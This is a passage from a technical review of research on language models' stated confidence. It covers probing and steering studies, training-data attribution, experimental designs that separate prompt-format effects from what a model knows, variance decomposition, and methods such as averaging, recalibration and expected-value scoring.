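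Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind is the first author of all three studies, so support from another group is valuable. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues interrupted three 32-billion-parameter models whenever they proposed an answer while reasoning, and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 9. They used the ratings to build a confidence direction. Steering Qwen 3 32B towards low confidence raised by 42 percentage points the probability that its next word was "Wait", "But" or similar, and steering it towards high confidence lowered that probability by 22 points.

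In the opposite test, a direction built from the difference between final and earlier answer proposals changed whether Qwen kept reasoning, but it moved the rating by only 1.2 points between the two extremes, compared with 4.3 for the confidence direction. The number therefore probably reflects more than commitment. Cheng and colleagues also report that the confidence direction still worked when they asked for a number from 1 to 100 or a choice of "low", "medium" or "high". Without steering, however, the ratings correlated only weakly with whether the model stopped (rank correlation 0.15).

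### Knowledge that doesn't reach the number

A model may contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the one it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports tests in which three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters attempted each question 50 times. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations, taken before the model answered, predicted its share of correct answers on each question with a correlation of 0.80. Another probe predicted stated confidence.

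The two probes read almost perpendicular directions. The *cosine* between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite, and here it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar infer that the model represents how likely its answer is to be right separately from how much confidence it states. Steering along a stated-confidence direction changed the stated number. In Llama-3.1-8B, average stated confidence on mathematics problems ranged from 18 to 86 depending on the steering, compared with 45 without it.

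The cosine is weaker evidence of separation than it seems. With thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular, and two probes with perpendicular directions can still give correlated readings if the activations they use vary together. The cosine also depends on how the directions are built. When Miao and Ungar used differences between averages instead, it reached 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 if the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. So the two signals are sometimes related, and asking for a solution and a confidence rating together may make them oppose each other.

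*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that probes could recover a well-calibrated signal from a forecasting model whose stated probabilities were overconfident. The signal was present before the model began to write its reasoning.

Probes also require caution, because one that predicts correctness may be tracking something else. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and applied it unchanged as the conversation continued. When the user asked the model to answer again, the probe's estimate that the model was right rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model stayed wrong. The probe seemed to track whether the model kept its answer. The pattern didn't hold up on new questions in four of the other models, so it may be specific to Qwen2.5-7B.

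### Tracing the number back to training text

Researchers can also look for the source of stated confidence in the training texts that taught the model to produce it. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) did this in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, mainly with OLMo models, whose training data is public. For each question, they retrieved ten texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the confidence request and the model's reply.

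They estimated each text's influence by comparing two *gradients*. A gradient describes how to adjust a model so that it finds a given passage more probable. If the gradient for a training text points the same way as the gradient for the conversation with the confidence reply, training on that text would have made the conversation more likely. Every content text was then compared with every confidence text:

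content grounding = pairs where the content text had more influence ÷ pairs where the confidence text had more

A value above 1 means that texts about the subject usually had more influence than texts about confidence.

| Model | Content grounding | Share of pairs won by content texts | Content grounding without the stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% | 1.41 |
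| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% | 1.17 |

The largest model relied most on texts about confidence, so it may have learned to sound confident from passages unrelated to the question. But the differences are modest, and three models are too few to establish a trend with size.

The last column raises a more serious doubt. When Xia and colleagues deleted the stated confidence from the conversation and repeated the calculation, the results were similar. They took this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the ratio mostly describes what influenced the rest of the conversation. The search also relied on shared words, so it could miss relevant texts that used different ones, and it considered only a few dozen texts per question from an enormous collection. The study is a reasonable first attempt, but it doesn't yet show where a particular confidence number, such as 95, came from.

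### Whether format alone could produce the number

Format alone does not produce Gemma 3's stated confidence. Moving activations between questions changed the model's internal estimate, and the stated number changed with it while the prompt stayed the same. The substitution test in Qwen2.5-3B leads to the same conclusion, since the model's leaning towards high numbers collapsed when the answer changed but the request did not.

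These experiments explain why the model gives one question a higher number than another under the same request, but they don't measure how much of the number comes from format. Most of them used one prompt at a time, so they would not detect a format that adds 20 points to every answer. The few comparisons across requests suggest that the model uses much the same internal signal under different formats and converts it to a number or label with varying success.

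The evidence from activations also covers a limited range of models:

| Study | Models examined internally | Formats compared internally |
|---|---|---|
| *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* | Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Magistral Small 24B | Numbers and labels, in Gemma only |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Llama 3.2 3B | Four wordings, in Qwen 3B only |
| *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* | Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | None |
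| Miao and Ungar | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | Rating alone, or with an answer |
| Cheng and colleagues | Olmo 3 32B, Qwen 3 32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | Two number scales and three labels |

These are all open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the evidence for closed models is only behavioural, mainly the commitment results for GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash.

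## Experiments that separate format effects from knowledge

An experimenter can vary the form of a confidence request separately from what the model knows about the question. Varying only the form shows how much of the stated number is a format effect. The experimenter can then keep the form and the question fixed and vary what the model knows, to test whether the rest depends on that knowledge or on something else about the question, such as its topic.

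### Same questions, different requests

In a fully crossed design, the model gets every question in every format. If half the questions came with a number scale and the other half with labels, any difference in confidence could come from the questions rather than the format. As in the proposed test of sample values, each request should start a new conversation, and all requests about a given question should show the model the same recorded answer.

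A fully crossed design needs many prompts when the confidence labels appear in a list, because five labels have 120 possible orders. *Counterbalancing* uses a small set of orders in which each label appears in each position equally often, and five rotations are enough. Reversed and irregular number scales can serve as further formats.

All these designs need to repeat identical prompts to get a baseline for noise, as Kim and colleagues did with reversed grading scales. Only changes larger than that baseline are evidence of a format effect. *I-CALM* (2026) averaged out this noise by making ten identical calls for each of 7,870 exam questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a study in which accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points, even though the models always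 chose the most probable token.

Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, applied survey techniques to text annotation. Three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, read the abstracts of 816 biomedical papers and chose whether each paper's main contribution was a hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Li then shuffled the options, moved the letters along with their options, and reversed the question by asking what was *not* the main contribution. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed. The smallest model changed 10.5% to 25.4%, depending on the technique, and the largest changed a little over 5% on average.

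These changes could alter a study's conclusions. With the 70-billion-parameter model's original labels, papers on technical advances received significantly fewer citations than papers with new findings, but the difference almost disappeared with its labels from the reversed question.

The Llama models are now old, and the results concern labels for papers, not stated confidence. None of Li's three techniques repeated the original prompt, so some of the changes may be noise. The reversed question was also harder because its options were pairs such as "new finding or new theory". A model could interpret the paper correctly and still answer wrongly because it mishandled the negation.

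### Dividing up the variation

With repeated, fully crossed data, researchers can divide confidence into parts:

confidence = overall mean + question + format + question-by-format + error

The question term is the difference between a question's confidence, averaged over formats, and the overall mean. The format term shifts confidence by the same amount for every question. The question-by-format term is the remaining variation other than noise, and it changes how questions rank from one format to another. The error term is the variation between identical requests.

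Suppose the overall mean is 80, one question averages 4 points above it, and one format averages 6 points above it. The sum is 80 + 4 + 6 = 90. If the model's repeated replies to that question in that format average 83, the question-by-format term is 83 − 90 = −7.

Suppose the variances across an experiment are 60 for questions, 40 for formats, 80 for the question-by-format interaction and 20 for error. *Ranking reliability* is the share of the variation between questions that comes from the question term and would therefore reappear in other formats. When all questions use the same format, the format term shifts their confidence numbers equally, so it drops out of the calculation.

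| Way of asking | Calculation | Ranking reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One format, once | 60 ÷ (60 + 80 + 20) = 60 ÷ 160 | 0.375 |
| One format, four times | 60 ÷ (60 + 80 + 5) = 60 ÷ 145 | 0.41 |
| Four formats, once each | 60 ÷ (60 + 20 + 5) = 60 ÷ 85 | 0.71 |
| A random format for each question | 60 ÷ (60 + 40 + 80 + 20) = 60 ÷ 200 | 0.30 |

Averaging over four formats divides both the question-by-format variance and the error variance by four, while repeating one format four times reduces only the error variance, which was already small.

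The expected correlation between confidence numbers from two different formats is also 0.375. Numbers from two identical requests would correlate at (60 + 80) ÷ 160 = 0.875, because the question-by-format term is the same both times. A researcher who only repeated one prompt would therefore think the ranking was very reliable. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) uses psychologists' names for these checks: test-retest reliability for identical requests and parallel-forms reliability for equivalent ones.

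Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.126 between confidence numbers and labels, which suggests that a single format captured very little of any ranking the formats shared. Kale found a correlation of 0.85 between two wordings in GPT-5, which suggests that one wording captured most of the ranking they shared. Xia and colleagues also compared confidence requests with different wordings and scales, and found that the numbers were more stable in larger models.

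Asking more questions doesn't remove a level shift. In the example, average confidence over 1,000 questions in one format has a variance of 40 + 160 ÷ 1,000 = 40.16, so its standard error is 6.3 points. Nearly all of the variance comes from the choice of format. Using four formats reduces the standard error to 3.2 points.

Messing applied this kind of analysis to evaluation scores. In safety ratings by model judges, the choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, the terms involving prompts contributed 2.7%. Confidence may behave differently, so researchers have to measure its variances separately. Messing also averages only over prompts that keep the same answer format, because a new format may measure something different. By that rule, researchers can average over several wordings of a request for a confidence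 number, but they should check that numbers and labels agree before combining them.

### Why a stable number can still be wrong

A high ranking reliability shows that some property of the questions affects confidence in every format, but that property may not be the model's knowledge. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 95 on every geography question and 75 on every music question, whatever the format, and is right 60% of the time on both. Its ranking reliability is 1, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

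In Li's annotations, among the papers that experts had classified as hypotheses, the labels that changed were in some comparisons more accurate than those that stayed the same. New findings made up 79% of all the papers, so a model that tended to choose that label would have consistently mislabelled the rarer kinds.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a similar gap in models' descriptions of their own behaviour. Each model answered 300 items 30 times, covering habits such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers. The scores were very stable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs, but their average correlation with people's ratings of how the models actually behaved was only 0.09.

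Even training a model to predict its own accuracy may not fix this. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering, the probability they would give the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with this probability (0.04). After training, a confidence value read from their internal states correlated with it at 0.73.

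However, on medical topics that were not in the training set, this value correlated more strongly with the consistency of Qwen3.5-9B's answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions were closer to the training questions, the value correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

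Lin describes a stricter standard, under which a measure is valid only if changes in the thing being measured cause changes in the score. To apply this standard to confidence, researchers have to change what the model knows.

### Same request, different knowledge

The table compares two extreme accounts, a format account in which the request alone determines the number and a knowledge account in which the number reflects only what the model knows about the answer.

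| What the experimenter varies | Format account | Knowledge account |
|---|---|---|
| Common or rare subjects | Same confidence | Confidence falls along with accuracy |
| Real or invented subjects | Same confidence | Very low confidence for invented ones |
| Events before or after training | Same confidence | Lower confidence for later events |
| Evidence in the prompt | No change | Confidence moves as far as the evidence warrants |
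| Newly trained facts | No change | Higher confidence for those facts only |
| Substituted answers | Same confidence | Higher confidence for right answers |

### Rare and invented subjects

A model could lower its confidence for rare subjects just because their names look unfamiliar, so comparing common and rare subjects isn't enough to show that confidence reflects knowledge. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) measures how widely Wikipedia's language editions cover the subject, how widely they cover the answer, and how many Wikipedia documents mention both. It then examines each measure with the others held constant. The paper measured confidence by token probability, but the same approach would work for stated confidence.

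A model that based its confidence on familiarity with the subject would be confident in both its correct answers and its errors about well-known subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted Llama-3-8B's answers by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. For the most viewed subjects, 52% of the answers were correct, and another 14% were errors that drew on things the model had learned about the subject. For the least viewed, these figures were 5% and 1%.

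*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a result close to what the format account predicts. Models were right 45% of the time when they chose a little-known name in a multiple-choice question, but only 3% of the time when they chose a very popular one. Their average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 throughout.

Questions about invented subjects separate format effects from knowledge more fully, because there is no fact to know. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that learns which letters tend to follow each other in real names of cities, drugs or diseases, and generates new names with the same patterns. The researchers remove any names that turn up in databases, word lists or web searches. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) adds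 names from fiction, which a model has probably seen in training although they refer to nothing real. If a model is more confident about the fictional names than the generated ones, familiarity affects its confidence separately from truth.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that models from four families stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, with AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36. AUROC would be 0.5 if the models gave the same confidence whatever the question, and above 0.5 if their confidence reflected knowledge. Stated confidence must therefore depend on something about the question or answer that correlates with error, possibly the style of fabricated answers or the kind of question that leads to them.

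### Later events and evidence in the prompt

Questions about events after a model's training ended make useful tests because the events are real and researchers know the answers. But a date in the question could by itself lower confidence. One solution is to ask two models whose training ended at different times about events between those two dates. If stated confidence reflects knowledge, the older model should be less confident about these events. Comparing the models on earlier events as well would account for any difference in their usual confidence.

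The closest published experiment measured decisions instead of stated confidence. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave models questions about events whose outcomes they could not know, along with a panel of real figures, a panel of invented figures or very little evidence. The models committed to an outcome 13.2 percentage points more often with real figures than with little evidence, and 12.3 points more often with invented ones. Three Claude models committed 40.3% of the time with either panel, but only 1.4% of the time with no panel. The models may have had no way to tell that the invented figures were false, so their similar response to both panels isn't surprising. It is more worrying that having any panel made them commit so much more often, since they could not know the outcome either way.

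Supplying evidence about an ordinary question gives more control, and sometimes an exact standard. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) told models that another model, whose answers had a stated chance of being right, agreed or disagreed with an initial answer to a two-choice question. For independent advice, the ideal response is:

new odds = old odds × adviser's accuracy ÷ (1 − adviser's accuracy)

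A model that starts at 75% confidence has odds of 3 to 1. If an adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees, the odds should rise to 12 to 1, or 92%. If the adviser disagrees, they should fall to 3 to 4, or 43%. According to the paper's title, models were overconfident in their initial choices and underconfident after criticism. This design tests both the direction and the size of the change in confidence, whereas Jhang's experiment with supporting and opposing sentences could test only the direction.

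*From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) added single sentences to reports about cyberattacks, then asked two models to extract details such as who was responsible. When the sentence named a false culprit, the models attributed the attack to it in 73.3% and 95.6% of cases. Their average stated confidence in the false details was 98.0 and 85.6, about the same as in the true ones. This high confidence is partly reasonable, because the task was to report what the text said. It is harder to defend when the added sentence mentioned a fake software vulnerability and explicitly called it unrelated to the case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still included the vulnerability 26.7% of the time, with an average confidence of 98.1.

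*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* varied both knowledge and format, using scenarios that did or didn't justify certainty. The model consistently expressed certainty when it was justified. When it wasn't, the model expressed certainty in 80% of cases on a numeric scale, 27% when it could abstain, and 14% when it answered in words. The model could therefore distinguish the scenarios, but an experiment using only the numeric scale would have missed most of the difference.

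### Newly trained facts

Researchers can also train a model on new facts and compare its stated confidence before and after. The question, answer and request for a confidence number stay the same, so any change has to come from the training. But training can make a model more confident in general, so the test also needs similar facts that the model didn't train on.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents that described invented things as real, then asked whether various things were "real" or "fictional" and compared the token probabilities of the two words. Before training, the model gave real things an average probability of 0.946 of being real and invented ones 0.008, a gap of 0.938. After one kind of training, the gap was 0.620. The probability for real things hardly changed, so the probability for invented ones must have risen to about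 a third. Supplying the false facts in the prompt instead left a gap of 0.842.

*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, tightly controlled experiment with the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, but reports no results. A model first trains on the correct sums, then on a fixed false answer for each one. In later stages it trains on only 57 of the sums, and the other 24 are used to test whether anything it learned carries over. For rules such as "add 18 to the correct sum", a control model trains on answers in the same range that follow no rule.

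Both designs measure token probability. To test stated confidence, researchers could train two copies of a model, each on a different half of a set of invented facts. If stated confidence reflects knowledge, each copy should be more confident about the half it was trained on. Any equal increase in confidence across both halves would be a side effect of training.

### Substituted answers

Changing the answer that a model rates is easier than changing the model. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, did this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They inserted an answer in place of the model's own, then let the model write only the probability that the answer was correct. The wrong answers were mostly errors that other models had made on the same question.

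| Comparison on the same questions | Difference in stated confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Right answer minus another model's wrong answer | 5.6 |
| Model's own wrong answer minus another model's wrong answer | 4.4 |
| Right answer minus the model's own wrong answer | −0.8 |
| Right answer in its standard form minus another accepted form (TriviaQA only) | 11.4 |

The right answer received higher confidence than another model's wrong answer in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. Counting ties as half, the right answer received higher confidence 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. On TriviaQA, the wording of a right answer affected confidence more than whether the answer was right. A right answer received 7.4 points more than a wrong answer when written in its standard form, but 1.9 points less when written in the other accepted form.

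Format alone can't explain these results either, because answers taken from unrelated questions received an average confidence of only 18. The models seem to have detected answers of the wrong kind, but had trouble separating true answers from plausible false ones. That may be due more to a lack of knowledge than to a fault in how they report it. On the questions with a plausible wrong answer, the models' accuracy was only 24%, so they often had little basis for preferring the right one. A better test of reporting would use only questions that a model answers correctly every time.

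Kim and Kang also checked whether inserting an answer changes confidence by itself. When they inserted the answer the model had already given, about 97% of the confidence numbers stayed the same, and the average changed by at most 2.2 points for any model and question set.

*ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) identifies models' failure to take their own answers into account as a main cause of overconfidence. Zhao and colleagues did see Qwen's tendency towards high numbers collapse when they replaced its answer, but they had selected errors for which substituting the correct answer had that effect.

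Wang and Stengel-Eskin, in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, suggest that an uncertain model may rely on whatever claim the prompt contains. For example, a model that doesn't know when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born might report high confidence that it was in 1980, and then report high confidence in a different year when asked about that one. Experimenters can detect this by adding up the confidence in several incompatible answers, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* did.

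### Controls

A prompt without content shows which confidence numbers the request produces by itself. The experimenter replaces the question and answer with a placeholder such as "N/A" and records the probability of each confidence number, much as the identical-option test does for lists. There seems to be no published test of this kind for stated confidence. If the placeholder prompt produced 95 as often as real questions do, that would be strong evidence that the model gives 95 by default. A reply of 0 would not rule out a default, because 0 is a sensible reply when there is nothing to be confident about.

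Another control tests how much the question's surface features can explain. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, a classifier that used only the words of the question often matched the probes. They also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, to measure chance performance, and on the model's input layer, where the last token contains nothing specific to the question. A probe there should have an AUROC near 0.5. In one combination of model and question set it reached 0.634, so they excluded that combination.

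For stated confidence, researchers could train a similar classifier to predict whether the model's answer is right, then check whether adding the stated number improves the prediction. They should test the classifier on topics that weren't in its training data, because otherwise it could just learn which topics the model is bad at.

Studies often compare stated confidence with a reference signal, usually token probability. Kim and Kang found that token probability is also sensitive to format. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness the same, and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set.

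| Prompt before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Question with an instruction to give only a short answer | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Request for a guess and its probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, much better than token probability after the plain question and somewhat worse after the full request. This could partly explain why studies disagree about which is better. Most of the change in token probability's AUROC came from the instruction to give a short answer, probably because a model without it might start with a full sentence, which lowers the probability of the bare answer.

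The choice of prompt mattered much less when the model chose a letter from a list. In that format, changing the prompt never changed whether stated confidence or token probability had the higher AUROC. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* used multiple-choice questions, so its analysis, which removed the variation that stated confidence shared with token probability, is probably less sensitive to the choice of prompt.

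Kim and Kang recommend that researchers report the full prompt for each measure, the exact answer the model rated, the rule for judging correctness, and AUROC as well as ECE. Correctness is the safest reference for separating format effects from knowledge. Token probability and sampling agreement can still show that a model has information its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

### A minimal design for a new model

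A developer could test a new model with 400 questions and about 13,000 short replies.

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Subject of the question | 150 common, 150 rare, 100 invented |
| Confidence request | 0 to 100; 3 to 38; five labels from most to least certain; the same labels in reverse |
| Answer to rate | The model's own answer and a rival |
| Identical repeats | Three |

Crossing these factors takes 400 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 9,600 replies. Measuring sampling agreement takes another 3,000, ten for each of the 300 real questions. The rest are initial answers and replies to some empty prompts. For real questions, the rival is the right answer if the model's own answer is wrong, and a plausible wrong answer otherwise. For invented subjects, both answers are plausible inventions.

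The questions have to be hard enough that the model gets a fair number wrong. With 150 right and 150 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.06. A small pilot can show which kinds of question are hard enough. Picking individual questions that the model got wrong would make it look more overconfident than it usually is.

After converting all replies to a common scale, the developer calculates the four variances, the correlations between formats and between repeats, and the AUROC for each request. The 24 ratings for one question are related, so they don't count as 24 independent observations. One remedy is to calculate margins of error by resampling whole questions. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists treating related ratings as independent among the common failures in such research. Lin also recommends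 recording the model version and date, since providers can update a model without notice.

| Measure | Result against the format account | Result against the knowledge account |
|---|---|---|
| Variances | Question variance is much larger than question-by-format variance | Question-by-format variance is larger than question variance |
| Real and invented subjects | Confidence is much lower for invented subjects | Confidence is about equal |
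| Right answer and rival | The right answer gets higher confidence in all four requests | No difference, even on questions the model always answers correctly |
| AUROC among equally familiar subjects | Clearly above 0.5 in all four requests | Near 0.5, although sampling agreement separates right from wrong answers |

The same model can produce results in both columns, since neither extreme account has to be true. For example, its confidence could be low for invented subjects in every format, while its ranking of the real questions changes with the format. Large question variance with an AUROC near or below 0.5 would count against both accounts. It would mean that the model's confidence consistently depends on some property of the questions other than whether its answers are right. The classifier based on the questions' words could help identify that property.

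## Ways to reduce format effects

How a developer can reduce format effects depends on their access to the model. Every chat service returns text, and some also return token probabilities. Training requires either an open model or a provider that offers training.

### Averaging over formats

A developer who can see only the model's text output can ask for confidence in the same answer in several formats, convert the replies to a common scale and average them. This ranks questions by confidence more reliably, because rank changes specific to one format partly cancel. Averaging can also cancel a bias that raises or lowers all the numbers, if the formats have opposite biases. Suppose a model writes every number 10 too high on any scale, and would otherwise report a confidence of 70. On a normal scale it writes 80. On a reversed scale, where 0 means certain, 70 becomes 30, so the model writes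 40, which converts back to 60. Averaging 80 and 60 gives 70.

Averaging can't remove a bias that all the formats share, such as extra confidence in the model's own answers. It also helps little when the formats already agree. *I-CALM* found that GPT-4o mini's stated confidence was about equally accurate under four paraphrased prompts. Varying the confidence request itself can help more. On Xia and colleagues' robustness measure, where 1 means no change, stated confidence scored 0.986 when they reworded the request for an answer but 0.913 when they changed the scale or key terms of the confidence request.

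Repeating one prompt is a poor substitute for varying the format. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked three small models for several guesses with confidence, did this three times and averaged the numbers. This barely reduced expected calibration error (ECE) compared with a single plain request, for example from 0.277 to 0.276 in Llama 3.1 8B. There seems to be no published test of averaging stated confidence over different scales and labels, so the expected benefit rests mostly on the variance calculation and on results from rubric grading, where a few label orders gave most of the improvement.

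### Asking for caution and boldness

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, shift the level of confidence on purpose. They ask each question five times, with instructions that range from "very cautious" to "very confident", and combine the replies:

final confidence = average confidence × share of answers that agree × steadiness

steadiness = 1 ÷ (1 + standard deviation ÷ average)

Suppose the five confidence numbers are 60, 80, 90, 95 and 100, and four of the five answers agree, which gives an agreement of 0.8. The average is 85 and the standard deviation is 14.1, so the steadiness is 0.86 and the final confidence is 85 × 0.8 × 0.86 = 58. The idea is that a model with good grounds for an answer will keep both the answer and its confidence number under instructions meant to shift them.

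The table compares this with five runs of one prompt, scored by how well the answers agree. The figures are averages over five question sets, with step-by-step reasoning.

| Method | LLaMA 3 70B, ECE | LLaMA 3 70B, AUROC | GPT-3.5, ECE | GPT-3.5, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain request | 0.122 | 0.565 | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Same prompt five times | 0.139 | 0.652 | 0.187 | 0.730 |
| Five levels of caution | 0.075 | 0.745 | 0.117 | 0.754 |

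For GPT-3.5, most of the gain in AUROC came from asking five times. Varying the instructions added little, though it added more for LLaMA 3. The GPT-3.5 comparison is less reliable because its results for the plain request differ from those reported elsewhere in the same paper. The method also chooses its final answer from the five replies, so part of the gain may come from changes in the answers.

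Neither of the last two factors in the formula can exceed 1, so the method can lower the average but not raise it. That helps an overconfident model but can harm a well-calibrated one. On business ethics questions, LLaMA 3's ECE rose from 0.078 to 0.136. These models are old, and newer ones may respond differently to an instruction to be cautious.

### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each stated number with an estimate of how often answers with that number are right. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested it on eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each correction used 200 questions with known answers, and Shen then checked it on new questions from the same set. Two of the methods have the same form:

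new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

*Platt scaling* fits both constants. Temperature scaling fits only a, which must be positive, and sets b to 0.

When a is positive, both methods keep the numbers in the same order, so AUROC, which depends only on that order, doesn't change. Shen proves this for any correction that always maps a higher number to a higher number. For Gemma 3 1B on science questions, Platt scaling lowered ECE from 0.687 to 0.030 but left AUROC at 0.516. A user could learn little more from the corrected numbers than that the model was right about a quarter of the time.

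In eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set, temperature scaling couldn't correct even the overall level of confidence. It multiplies the log-odds by a positive constant, so confidence that starts above 50% stays above 50%. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of questions about common misconceptions, so its ECE could not fall below 0.276 if all its numbers started above 50%. The best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283.

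A third method, *isotonic regression*, fits a rising staircase instead of a smooth curve. It calibrated about as well as Platt scaling, but it gives every number on the same step the same value, which reduced the number of distinct confidence values from 20.2 to 5.3 on average.

A correction also applies only to the conditions in which the developer fitted it. Shen chose confidence thresholds meant to keep errors below 20% on science questions, then used them on the misconception questions. The error rate exceeded 20% by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points in the five models tested. Changing the confidence scale could cause the same failure, so each format needs its own correction.

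Recalibration can undo a rank change if the developer knows what caused it. For example, if confidence depends on a question's place in a batch, the developer can fit a separate correction for each place. A stated 90 might then become 80 for the first question and 60 for the fifth, which changes how the two answers rank by confidence.

### Using the probabilities behind the number

When token probabilities are available, the developer can replace the printed number with its *expected value*, the average of all possible numbers weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model gives "95" a probability of 0.6, "90" 0.3 and "50" 0.1:

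0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 89

For another question, the model might assign a probability of 0.6 to "95", 0.3 to "100" and 0.1 to "90". It would probably print 95 for both questions, but the expected value for this one is 96, so the two no longer have the same confidence score.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) tested language models' confidence estimates on four tasks: two kinds of sentiment rating, sorting questions by topic, and judging whether products match a search. On 872 film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half of its replies were 95. A scale from 0 to 9 didn't help, because most replies were then 8 or 9.

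With so few confidence values, a user has few thresholds to choose from. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of the film reviews gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next available threshold gave 98.7% but discarded 39.7%. The same reviews had 630 different expected values, so the user could reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1%.

The small number of values also affects how the methods rank. Researchers often plot accuracy on the answers they keep against the share they discard, then measure the area under the curve (AUARC). Linear interpolation joins the thresholds with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy level until the next threshold. The table gives averages over the four tasks for Qwen3-32B, with cost relative to asking for a label alone.

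| Method | AUARC, linear (rank) | AUARC, stepwise (rank) | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement, four samples | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
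| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Expected value | Not given | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |

Sampling agreement falls from first place to last, probably because of the end of the curve, where accuracy is 100% by convention once everything has been discarded. If all four samples agree on 90% of the texts, and 72% of those answers are right, a straight line from 72% to 100% adds an area of 0.9 × 0.28 ÷ 2 = 0.126, although no threshold can reach the accuracies along it. This is close to the actual drop of 0.125.

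Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore recommend stepwise interpolation. It slightly understates the accuracy a user could get in the middle of the curve, where discarding a random part of a tied group can raise accuracy a little. It is correct at the end of the curve, where all the remaining answers are tied and discarding some at random doesn't make the others more accurate.

Using the expected value instead of the printed number improved AUARC by 2.3 points without extra compute, but it improved AUROC by only 0.009 and ECE by only 0.001. Its main benefit was a wider choice of thresholds. It doesn't correct overconfidence, and if a format makes high numbers more probable, the expected value rises too.

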